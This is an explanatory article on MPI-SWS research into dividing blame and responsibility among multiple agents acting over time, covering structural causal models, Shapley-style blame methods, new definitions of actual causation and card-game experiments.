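# Blame and responsibility in multi-agent sequential decision making: the work of Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic at MPI-SWS

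## The problem and the formal tools

Responsibility attribution means determining how much each of several agents, which may be people or programs, contributed to a shared outcome. This is harder when the agents act repeatedly and react to one another. Between 2021 and 2024, Stelios Triantafyllou, Goran Radanovic and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, published three mathematical approaches to the problem.

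*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), the latest of the three papers, takes its main example from an intensive care unit. An AI system examines a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends a treatment. A clinician sees the patient's condition and the recommendation, then accepts the recommendation or chooses another treatment. The patient's condition changes, and the process repeats. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C at the start and the patient later died. How much did the AI contribute to the death?

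Asking whether the patient would have lived had the AI recommended another treatment, E, does not settle how much of the outcome to attribute to the AI, because the answer can be yes for different reasons. E may be better for the patient. Or this clinician might have rejected E in favour of another treatment that worked. The patient would then have lived without receiving E, and it seems odd to attribute the whole difference to the AI. Over several rounds, the effects of the agents' actions become harder to separate. A different treatment changes the patient's condition, which changes what the clinician does next, and the AI's later recommendations change in turn. In the authors' words, the effects are "interleaved rather than isolated".

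Earlier actions can also leave a later agent with no good options. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) describes a city where a separate program controls the traffic lights at each junction. If a driver waits far too long at one junction, the program there may have made a mistake, or earlier mistakes at other junctions may have made the delay unavoidable. An engineer with time to repair only a few programs needs to know which of these happened.

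Adish Singla, also at MPI-SWS, worked with Triantafyllou and Radanovic on the 2021 and 2022 papers. Their co-authors in 2024 were Aleksa Sukovic, of MPI-SWS and Saarland University, and Debmalya Mandal, who did the work at MPI-SWS before joining the University of Warwick. The German Research Foundation (DFG) partly funded the 2022 and 2024 papers through its project *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (467367360), which has supported an independent research group since 2022. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Much of the project concerns robustness, the ability to cope with adversaries and uncertainty. The rest concerns accountability, including the design of systems that assign responsibility for outcomes.

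*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes accountability as typically involving actors who justify their decisions and face consequences for them. Justification requires explanations, and fair consequences require some way to determine how responsible each actor was for the outcome. The three papers formalize only this attribution of responsibility. They contain no method for an agent to explain its decisions and no rule for turning a score into a penalty.

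Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic had earlier formal work to build on. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) scores whole groups by what they could have avoided through coordination, then divides the score among the members, but it allows each agent only one action and leaves sequences of actions to future work. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) models sequences as games that branch move by move and in which players may not know everything that has happened. According to Triantafyllou, however, nobody had studied responsibility in the two models that reinforcement learning researchers commonly use for several agents acting over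 time.

### Two models of agents acting over time

Both models use the idea of a policy, which is an agent's rule for choosing actions given what it knows. The rule may involve chance. For example, the hospital AI might recommend antibiotics for the same condition seven times in ten and a ventilator the other three.

A multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP) describes a world in which every agent sees the full state. In the simulator behind the sepsis experiments, for example, the state includes four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes. At each step, every agent chooses an action using its own policy. The current state and the agents' combined actions then determine the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that earlier history has no further influence. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

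The 2021 paper measures how well a team does in an MMDP by its expected discounted return. At every step the team earns a reward, a number that the modeller sets. Later rewards count for less, because each further step multiplies the reward by a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 in each of three steps adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The expected discounted return, written J(π), is the average of this sum over all the runs that the agents' joint policy π could produce, weighted by their probability. Because J(π) is an average over runs, a hospital team with an excellent J(π) will still lose some patients.

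Often no agent sees the full state. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses the model named in its title (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent receives only its own partial observation of the state. For example, a traffic-light program might see only one junction. An agent's information state is what it has retained from its past observations and actions, and its policy assigns actions to information states rather than to true states of the world. An information state can be detailed, like that of a card player who remembers every discard, or crude, like that of a player who keeps track only of the cards in hand, the current prize and which side is ahead.

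### What would have happened otherwise

MMDPs and Dec-POMDPs supply probabilities, which are not enough to determine what would have happened in a particular run if an agent had acted differently. For example, the model gives the chance of each possible next state if the AI had recommended E, but not which state this patient would have reached that day.

The authors therefore rewrite the model as a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and a noise term. The next state becomes a deterministic function of the current state, the agents' actions and noise, so all the randomness comes from the noise. Each agent's action gets an equation of the same kind, with noise to account for any randomness in the policy. Lars Buesing and colleagues showed in 2018 that any model of a single agent with partial observations can be rewritten this way, and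 their result extends to several agents.

The equations can be used to compute a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same run, with the same noise, if some action had been different. Suppose that recovery depends on a noise term that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Under treatment C the patient recovers if the noise is below 0.3, and under E if it is below 0.6. The patient received C and died. Computing what would have happened under E takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction.

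1. Infer the noise from the run. The patient died under C, so the noise was at least 0.3 and could lie anywhere between there and 1.
2. Change the action. Strike out the equation that chose the treatment and write E in its place.
3. Replay the run with the inferred noise. The patient recovers if the noise lies between 0.3 and 0.6, which has a probability of 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

A new patient who received E would have a 60% chance of survival. This patient's chance was lower because the death under C is evidence of bad luck, and E could have overcome only some of that bad luck. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call predictions about new patients forward-looking and answers about past cases retrospective.

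In a longer run, the replay also covers every later step. Agents whose actions nobody has altered respond to the new circumstances through their own equations, so the calculation includes the clinician's reaction to E. When the run leaves the noise uncertain, one can draw many noise values that fit it and average the results. Triantafyllou and colleagues drew 100 for each effect in their 2024 experiments. In their 2022 paper, they assumed that the noise was fully known, so each change of action led to exactly one alternative run.

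All of this presupposes the right equations, and data may not single them out. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a simple demonstration from Pearl. A player guesses the result of a fair coin toss. In one version of the game a correct guess wins. In another the guess has no effect, and the player wins whenever the coin lands heads. Either way the player wins half the time, whatever the guess. The same thing can happen with two treatments if half of all patients survive under each and a hidden coin stands for the noise:

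| Hidden coin | Same-fate model, treatment C | Same-fate model, treatment E | Opposite-fate model, treatment C | Opposite-fate model, treatment E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | survives | survives | survives | dies |
| Tails | dies | dies | dies | survives |

If a patient received C and died, E would have changed nothing in the same-fate model but would certainly have saved the patient in the opposite-fate model. Neither past records nor a randomized trial can distinguish the two models, because each patient receives only one treatment and nobody sees the coin. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that whether an untreated patient who died would have lived with treatment is a question about two worlds at once, whereas observed and experimental frequencies describe only one at a time.

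Either model could be correct. The opposite-fate model would be correct if the disease had two undiagnosed forms and each treatment cured only one of them. The choice of model determines whether the AI that recommended C made any difference to the death.

Researchers deal with this by adding an assumption about the noise. Oberst and Sontag proposed counterfactual stability: when an action changes, the outcome may switch to an alternative only if the change has made that alternative more likely relative to the outcome that occurred. They also built a class of models, the Gumbel-Max SCMs, that always has this property. The 2022 paper uses these models in its experiments. In 2024 the MPI-SWS group relied instead on noise monotonicity. Roughly, this means one can rank the possible outcomes so that higher noise never moves the result down the ranking, whatever the agents do.

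In the coin example, both assumptions select the same-fate model. In the earlier example, with survival rates of 30% and 60%, both give 43%, though other equations with the same survival rates would give as much as 86%. The assumptions may well be reasonable, but Oberst and Sontag say clearly that data cannot test them. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that the choice of model can strongly affect which actions count as causes.

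### Expected outcomes and actual ones

Triantafyllou adopts the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what one can expect across all the runs that the agents might produce, so it doesn't need a counterfactual about a single run. Backward-looking responsibility concerns one run that happened. At the traffic lights, a forward-looking method would divide up the extra waiting time that drivers can expect in general, while a backward-looking one would deal with a particular jam. Baier and colleagues made much the same distinction for games.

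An agent can do well when judged by its effect on the team's expected results but badly when judged by its part in a particular outcome, or the reverse. For example, a doctor who follows the best available policy does not lower the team's expected results but may still have chosen the drug that killed a particular patient. A reckless doctor may lower the expected results yet harm no one on a given day.

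The 2021 paper is forward-looking. It uses "blame" for the score that assigns an agent a share of the gap between the best J(π) the agents could have achieved together and the J(π) their actual policies give. Chockler and Halpern had used the word for the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame in the 2021 sense depends on the agents' policies and on the probabilities in the MMDP. It requires no noise model, so there is no need to choose between same-fate and opposite-fate equations.

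The 2022 paper is backward-looking, since its method starts from one failed run and searches for the actions that caused the failure. Triantafyllou made this classification before the 2024 paper appeared, but that paper's main measure also starts from a single run that has already happened, so it is backward-looking too. Both later methods therefore depend on assumptions about unobserved noise.

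## Dividing blame for poor average performance

In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues call the gap between a team's best possible expected return and its actual one the team's inefficiency, Δ:

Δ = J(π*) − J(π)

Here π is the agents' actual joint policy and π* is the best joint policy they could have followed. A method for dividing blame gives each agent i a score β_i of zero or more.

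Suppose that a hospital's AI and clinician have an expected return of 60 and that the best pair of policies would bring 80. Δ is then 20, but that number alone does not show how much to attribute to each of them. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic therefore also calculate the marginal inefficiency of each group of agents S, written Δ_S, which is how much expected return would rise if the agents in S switched to their best policies while everyone else kept theirs. If the AI could raise the return to 65 by changing alone, and the clinician could raise it to 70, the AI's marginal inefficiency is 5, the clinician's is 10, and the pair's is 20. The pair's figure exceeds the sum of the other two by 5 because some of the gain arises only if both change, and the methods differ largely in how they treat gains of this kind.

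All five methods in the paper use only the Δ_S values. The order of events affects blame only through these values, so each method assigns the same blame to a team that acts once and a team that acts for months if their Δ_S values match. Two agents form three non-empty groups, four form 15, and twenty form more than a million. Each group requires its own search for the best policies, and the authors list scaling to more agents among the open problems.

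### What a division should satisfy

Several of the paper's requirements come from game theory, including work on how people should split a shared cost. Validity means that the agents' blame adds up to no more than Δ. Efficiency is stricter and requires the total to equal Δ, so that all of the blame is handed out. Rationality applies the cap to every group, so the members of a group S together receive no more than Δ_S. In the hospital example, validity would allow a method to give the AI all 20 points, but rationality would limit the AI to 5, because that is all it could have gained alone.

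Symmetry requires equal blame for two agents if exchanging one for the other never changes a group's marginal inefficiency. Invariance requires zero blame for any agent who is not pivotal, that is, one whose joining never changes any group's marginal inefficiency. Under contribution monotonicity, if an agent's joining adds at least as much to every group's marginal inefficiency in one situation as in another, the agent's blame must be at least as high in the first.

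Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic add a requirement of their own, performance monotonicity. If one agent switches to a policy that gives the team an equal or higher return, and everyone else's policy stays fixed, that agent's blame must not increase. Otherwise, an agent who wanted to avoid blame might have a reason to keep the worse policy.

A method that assigned everyone zero blame would satisfy all of these requirements except efficiency, but it would explain nothing. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic therefore also consider how much blame a method distributes in total.

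### Five methods

In the formulas below, the sums run over every group S without agent i, including the empty group. S′ is S with i added, s is the number of agents in S, n is the number in the team, and p is the number of pivotal agents in S′. The last two columns apply each formula to the hospital example.

| Method | Blame β_i | AI | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-efficient rationality | maximize Σ β_i, with the blame of every group S at most Δ_S | 5 | 10 |
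| Marginal contribution | Δ_i | 5 | 10 |
| Shapley value | Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × (Δ_S′ − Δ_S) | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Banzhaf index | Σ [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] × (Δ_S′ − Δ_S) | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Average participation | Σ [1 / (2ⁿ − 1)] × Δ_S′ / p if i is pivotal, otherwise 0 | 5 | 6.7 |

Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as rationality allows. Several divisions may do this equally well, so the user may need a rule for choosing among them. Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have gained by changing alone. In the hospital example, the two methods give the same division, which leaves 5 of the 20 points unassigned.

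The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average of what an agent adds by switching to its best policy, taken over every order in which the agents could switch one at a time. The AI adds 5 if it switches first and 10 if it switches second, so its Shapley value is 7.5. The Banzhaf index, which began as a measure of voting power, gives equal weight to each group of agents that could have switched earlier, rather than to each order. The two methods give the same result for two agents but can differ for three or more, and the Banzhaf total may then be more or less than Δ.

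Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic proposed average participation. The method splits the marginal inefficiency Δ_S of each non-empty group S equally among the group's pivotal members, then averages the results over all groups. In the hospital example, the AI gets all 5 points from the group containing only itself and half of the pair's 20. Dividing these 15 points by the three groups gives the AI a blame of 5. The total blame is always the average of the Δ_S values, which here is about 11.7, so more than 8 of the pair's 20 points are not assigned to anyone.

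| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| Rationality | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Symmetry | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
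| Performance monotonicity | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |

Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value combines efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, and Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic show that his result carries over to MMDPs. They also prove that average participation is the only method with a different set of properties. That theorem is a weaker argument for its method, because one of the properties sets the total blame to the average of the Δ_S values, and few people would have asked for that total in advance. The Shapley value is still used for problems of this kind. Mu and Najib (2026) apply it to backward-looking responsibility in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. *Agents that Matter* (2026) also covers two variants of it, one for agents in predefined groups and one for agents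 who can communicate only along certain links.

### How an improvement can increase blame

No method in the table has both efficiency and performance monotonicity. The authors prove that this is unavoidable for any method that also has symmetry and invariance. Their proof uses two agents who each choose an action once, 0, 1 or 2, and then share a reward:

| | Agent 2 takes 0 | Agent 2 takes 1 | Agent 2 takes 2 |
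|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 takes 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 takes 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

At first both agents take action 0 and earn nothing, so Δ is 2. Either agent could have secured the full 2 by switching to action 2. Their positions are identical, so symmetry requires equal blame, and efficiency requires the blame to total 2, so each agent receives 1.

Now agent 1 switches to action 1 while agent 2 stays with 0, which raises the return to 0.9 and lowers Δ to 1.1. When agent 1 takes action 1, the reward is 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 can no longer improve the return alone. Agent 2 also adds nothing when agent 1 is free to change too, so invariance requires its blame to be 0. Efficiency then requires agent 1 to receive all the blame, which rises from 1 to 1.1 even though agent 1's switch improved the team's return.

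This is a defensible description of the new situation, because only agent 1 can now fix the problem, and its own choice took that ability away from agent 2. However, it creates a bad incentive. Agent 1 could avoid all blame by taking action 2, but if it is choosing only between actions 0 and 1, it gets less blame for action 0, which earns the team nothing.

Average participation does better here. Calculated from the paper's formula, agent 1's blame starts at (2 + 2/2)/3 = 1 and falls to (1.1 + 1.1)/3, or about 0.73. But the result depends on the size of the improvement. If every 0.9 in the table were 0.1, agent 1's switch would still help the team, raising its return from 0 to 0.1, yet agent 1's blame under average participation would rise from 1 to (1.9 + 1.9)/3, or about 1.27. In this game, the method lowers agent 1's blame for the switch only if the team's return rises by more than 0.5.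 A method with efficiency, symmetry and invariance would require a rise of more than 1.

When an agent improves, the marginal inefficiency of every group that includes the agent falls by exactly the size of the improvement, because the best the group can achieve does not depend on what the agent was doing before. Average participation adds up only these groups, so the agent's score also falls, provided the same agents remain pivotal. In the example, agent 2 stops being pivotal, so agent 1 no longer shares the blame with anyone. The Shapley value has a further weakness because it subtracts the marginal inefficiency of groups without the agent, which an improvement can also shrink. Here, agent 2's marginal inefficiency fell from 2 to 0.

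For average participation, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic therefore prove only the weaker form of performance monotonicity, which compares policies that leave the set of pivotal agents unchanged. The example with 0.1 shows that Triantafyllou overstated the result in his 2023 summary, where he described the method as a way to guarantee that agents always have an incentive to reduce inefficiency.

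Marginal contribution does have full performance monotonicity. Agent 1's score falls from 2 to 1.1 in the original example, and from 2 to 1.9 in the version with 0.1. But the two agents start with a combined blame of 4, when the inefficiency is only 2.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic also tested performance monotonicity in a simulation called Gridworld, where two agents control one figure on an 8-by-8 grid. The first agent steers, and the second can override it. An override produces the best move but subtracts 0.05 from the team's score. Reaching the goal adds 1, and entering a dangerous cell subtracts 0.5. The first agent follows the best policy with 40% probability. Otherwise it uses its own policy, which sometimes treats dangerous cells as harmless.

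The second agent uses a model of the first to decide when to override. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic varied the probability that this model assumed. The second agent does best for the team when its model assumes the correct value of 40%, so a performance-monotonic method should give it the least blame at that value. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, did not.

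This probably follows from the Shapley formula, in which half of the second agent's blame score measures what it would add after the first agent had already switched to perfect steering. Every override would then waste 0.05. The second agent is therefore blamed for overrides that the first agent's real mistakes make worthwhile, and it may lower its score by trusting the first agent too much.

### When agents can improve only together

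Marginal contribution fails when no agent can improve the result alone, although it looks attractive after these tests. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic show this with a second simulation, Graph, in which four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. At each step that counts, the team earns +1 if the combined weight of the agents on the lower path reaches a threshold, and −1 otherwise. All four agents always take the upper path, so the team always fails.

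A group whose weights reach the threshold could recover all of Δ by changing its policies, and any other group could recover nothing. This makes it possible to derive the total blame directly from the definitions:

| Threshold | Fewest agents needed | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Δ | 4Δ | Δ | 0.5Δ | Δ |
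| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Δ | 1.25Δ | Δ/3 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Δ | 0.75Δ | 2Δ/15 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Δ | 0.5Δ | Δ/15 |

These derived totals agree with the pattern in the paper's simulation results. At threshold 1, marginal contribution assigns too much blame, because any one of the four agents could have fixed everything, so each receives the full Δ. At threshold 7, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign no blame, while the Banzhaf index assigns more than Δ. Average participation never assigns more than Δ, but it assigns less as the task demands more coordination.

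At threshold 7, five of the 15 groups can succeed: agents 3 and 4; agents 1, 2 and 4; agents 1, 3 and 4; agents 2, 3 and 4; and the whole team. Agent 4 belongs to all five. The Shapley value assigns agents 1 to 4 blame equal to 1/12, 1/12, 1/4 and 7/12 of Δ, respectively.

Average participation gives them 11/180, 11/180, 17/180 and 21/180, so agent 4 gets less than twice as much as agent 1. The division is more even because the method gives pivotal agents a share even in groups that do not need them. For example, agents 3 and 4 can reach the threshold without agent 2, but agent 2 still receives a third of the score for the group of all three. This makes the method much less useful than the Shapley value for deciding which agent to repair first.

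### When the policies are uncertain

The calculations so far assume that the agents' policies are known exactly, but an investigator may have to estimate them from records of what the agents did. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that an agent should not receive more blame merely because of this uncertainty. They call this requirement Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

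Suppose the records fit a range of possible policies. Using the single best estimate is simple but can overstate the team's inefficiency, and with it the total blame. One remedy is to use the plausible joint policy that gives the team the highest return. The total then cannot exceed the true Δ, though an individual agent may still receive too much. To achieve Blackstone consistency, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic find, for each agent separately, the plausible joint policy that gives that agent the least blame. If an agent's blame could be anywhere from 3 to 5, the agent receives 3. The guarantee holds only if the range of plausible policies includes the true one.

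This minimum is hard to find exactly, so for the Shapley value Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic compute a lower bound. For each group, they take the lowest plausible return with the agent included and the highest plausible return without the agent, even if no single joint policy could produce both. This can only reduce the agent's blame.

In both simulations, the best estimate typically gave agents too much blame, and the excess grew with uncertainty. The Blackstone-consistent version of the Shapley value never blamed them too much, but the total blame it assigned shrank as uncertainty grew. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality fared worst, assigning zero total blame even at fairly low uncertainty. Average participation stayed closest to the scores it would have given with known policies. This is a somewhat modest achievement, because a method that always assigns zero would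 be perfectly stable, and average participation assigns less blame than the Shapley value to begin with.

Blackstone consistency also makes the calculation slower. On a laptop, computing the Shapley value for Graph took about 2 seconds with known policies and about 92 seconds with Blackstone consistency. Most of the extra time goes into solving separate worst-case problems for each group, which is a concern for larger teams.

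Assigning too little blame is also harmful. If penalties are based on blame, agents who behave badly are penalized less than they should be and have less reason to improve. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic acknowledge this conflict between protecting agents from unjust blame and giving them an incentive to do well, but do not propose a way to resolve it.

### Outcomes and broken rules

All five methods assign blame based only on how an agent's policy affects the team's return. A common objection is that this ignores whether anyone broke a rule. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic illustrate the objection with two drivers who collide at an intersection while travelling below the speed limit. The second driver ran a stop sign but, in the example, could have done nothing to prevent the crash. The first driver broke no law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. An outcome-based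 method assigns more blame to the first driver, while a rule-based method assigns more to the second.

The authors reply that judging by rules has its own problems, since avoiding a crash may matter more than keeping to the speed limit. They chose to judge by outcomes because outcomes give clear and practical guidance, at least where one can plausibly estimate what would have happened otherwise. They present their approach as a complement to rule-based judgments.

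A modeller could also build the rule into the reward, for example by subtracting points whenever a driver ignores a stop sign. The second driver could then have improved the return by stopping, and would receive some blame. The amount would depend on the size of the penalty, which the modeller has to choose before using any of the five methods.

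## Finding the actions that caused one failure

In their 2022 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues define the actual causes of a failed run as minimal sets of actions that brought about the failure. They use these sets to give each agent a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1.

### Two poisonings

Under the but-for test, a standard test of causation in law, a set of actions is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without them. More exactly, the actions and the outcome must both have occurred, replacing the actions with some alternative must prevent the outcome, and no smaller set may pass the test. In the replay with the alternative actions, the agents' policies determine all other actions.

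Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic show where this goes wrong with the example of an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it already contains poison. In the actual run, the assassin poisons the water at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

Removing the first poisoning does not save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water at the second chance. The victim survives only if the replay sets both actions to "do not poison". The but-for cause of the death is therefore a pair of actions, poisoning the water and later leaving it alone. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic find this counter-intuitive, because the later action needs changing only in the replay, where the assassin finds clean water and would poison it.

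Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl extended the but-for test to handle such cases. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which Halpern published in 2015, allows a contingency, which means the test may hold some other actions fixed as they were in the actual run. In this example, the assassin left the water alone at the second chance. If that action is held fixed, removing the first poisoning saves the victim, so the first poisoning alone is the cause.

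The authors prefer this answer, but their other example is a problem for the Halpern–Pearl definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches, then poisons the other drink. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. In the actual run, the bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

Poisoning the wine is a cause under both definitions, since poison in the water would have been harmless. Putting the antidote in the water is also a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because the test holds the assassin's action fixed, and the victim would then live if the antidote were in the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote.

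### A definition that uses information states

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic draw two requirements from these examples. One, called Counterfactual Eligibility, is that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent's information state at that moment is the same in the replay as in the actual run. The but-for answer in the water example fails this requirement because, at the second chance, the assassin finds poisoned water in the actual run and clean water in the replay.

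Actual Cause-Witness Minimality applies the "no smaller set" rule to the cause and its contingency together. The case against the bodyguard fails this requirement because it uses two actions, the bodyguard's and the assassin's, when changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

The new definition meets both requirements. As a procedure, it has three steps:

1. Find a but-for cause, along with replacement actions that prevent the outcome.
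2. Replay the run with those replacements, and compare each agent's information state at each replaced action with what it was in the actual run.
3. Where the information state is unchanged, the action is part of the cause. Where it has changed, the action becomes a contingency.

In the water example, step 1 gives the two actions at the water. The assassin's information state is unchanged at the first chance to poison it but not at the second, so only the first poisoning is a cause. In the antidote example, step 1 gives only the poisoning of the wine, and the assassin's information state is unchanged at that point.

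| Definition | Causes in the water example | Causes in the antidote example |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | poisoning the water and later leaving it alone, as a pair | poisoning the wine |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | poisoning the water | poisoning the wine; putting the antidote in the water |
| New definition | poisoning the water | poisoning the wine |

These verdicts rest on intuitions that a defender of the Halpern–Pearl definition may not share. The wine contained poison and no antidote, so in a plain sense the bodyguard's choice contributed to the death. The authors reply that the assassin would have reacted, but this is less decisive than it looks, because in the water example they accept a test that holds the assassin's later action fixed, although the assassin would have reacted there too. Only the minimality requirement separates the two cases.

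Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had already proposed avoiding some odd verdicts by disregarding replays that are less normal than what happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this does not help here. The victim survives only if the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink, which is abnormal when the assassin is watching and wants the victim dead. Disregarding such replays clears the bodyguard, but it also clears the assassin and leaves the death with no cause.

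Under the new definition, causes also depend on the agents' policies, which may not be clear from the run. If the assassin always poisoned the wine without looking, the recorded actions would be the same. But moving the antidote to the wine would now have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice would be a cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, adapted to agents, is m/k, where m is the number of the agent's actions in a cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. If an agent has actions in several causes, its score is the highest m/k. In an 11–0 vote, six voters would have to switch to reverse the result, so each voter scores 1/6. Each majority voter in a 6–5 vote scores 1. The bodyguard scores 1/2 under the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause and 0 under the new one.

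This formula has a loophole that gives a more determined assassin a lower responsibility score for the same death. If the assassin's policy were to poison the water only at the first chance, the cause would need no contingency, and the score would be 1/1. If the policy is to poison the water at every chance, the contingency raises k to 2, and the score falls to 1/2.

Triantafyllou and colleagues close the loophole by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of k, so the assassin's score is 1 under either policy. Like performance monotonicity in the 2021 paper, this change is meant to keep an agent from gaining from a worse policy.

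They also replace the single highest value with a weighted average:

Σ b_c (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c

The sums run over all cause-witness pairs c. A witness consists of the replacement actions and any contingency that together show something to be a cause. The user chooses the weights b_c, so this is a family of methods.

### The card-game experiment

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two agents form one team and play against a team of two opponents. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round a prize card appears, each player chooses a card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the value of the prize. If the totals are tied, neither team wins it. The agents follow fixed rules, and their opponents choose partly at random.

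In one game with N = 5, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and every player matched every prize, so the game ended 0–0. Even this simple draw has 19 cause-witness pairs, which contain nine distinct causes. One cause is agent 0's opening 5. If agent 0 had opened with a 1 or a 2, the team would have lost the largest prize but won the game by a point. Agent 1's opening 5 is also a cause, but only with a contingency. In most of the pairs, that contingency is one of agent 1's later cards.

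The choice of formula matters a great deal here. The scores below follow from the paper's list of pairs:

| Method | What it counts | Agent 0 | Agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern | the pair with the agent's highest m/k | 1 | 0.5 |
| AC | each distinct cause once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| ACCS | each combination of cause and replacement actions once | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| ACW | every pair equally | 0.32 | 0.61 |
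| ACW-I | every pair, weighted by the gain in score | 0.29 | 0.66 |

Agent 0 is twice as responsible as agent 1 under the first method and less than half as responsible under the last, although the causes are the same. The paper does not say which weights are right.

The main experiment used hands of 4 to 8 cards, with 50 lost or drawn games for each size. In six-card games, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, the Halpern–Pearl causes included two or more actions that break Counterfactual Eligibility, and the but-for causes included three or more. Most of these games had at least 13 causes, and typically four or more Halpern–Pearl causes broke the minimality requirement, which the but-for definition always satisfies.

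The authors then corrected the violations and recalculated the scores. The largest combined change in the two agents' scores in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the method, so a typical change may be much smaller. With the Chockler–Halpern formula, correcting for minimality changed the scores in only one of the 250 games. Because the authors tested the older definitions against requirements of their own, the experiment shows that the disagreement is common and can matter, but not which side is right.

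All of this assumes that the investigator knows the agents' policies and the noise, which here determines the opponents' cards. The Gumbel-max model gives each available card a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The opponent plays the card with the highest score. A replay keeps the random numbers and updates the probabilities to fit the new situation.

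Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic found the causes by exhaustive search. To keep the results readable, they limited each cause and its contingency to at most four actions in total.

### Searching without trying everything

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as runs get longer. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces it with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of choices through repeated simulation and returns more often to branches that have scored well.

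Along each path through their tree, the algorithm picks a time step, an agent and a replacement action, then either stops or adds another replacement. If the replacements reverse the outcome, the algorithm skips larger sets that contain them, since those cannot be minimal. The score for a path combines one agent's m/k with a hint, such as how much closer the team came to winning. The search targets each agent in turn.

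Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on Team Goofspiel and on team versions of Euchre and Spades. With ten-card hands and known noise, the method found the exact scores within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. An exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and more than 6.2 billion in Spades.

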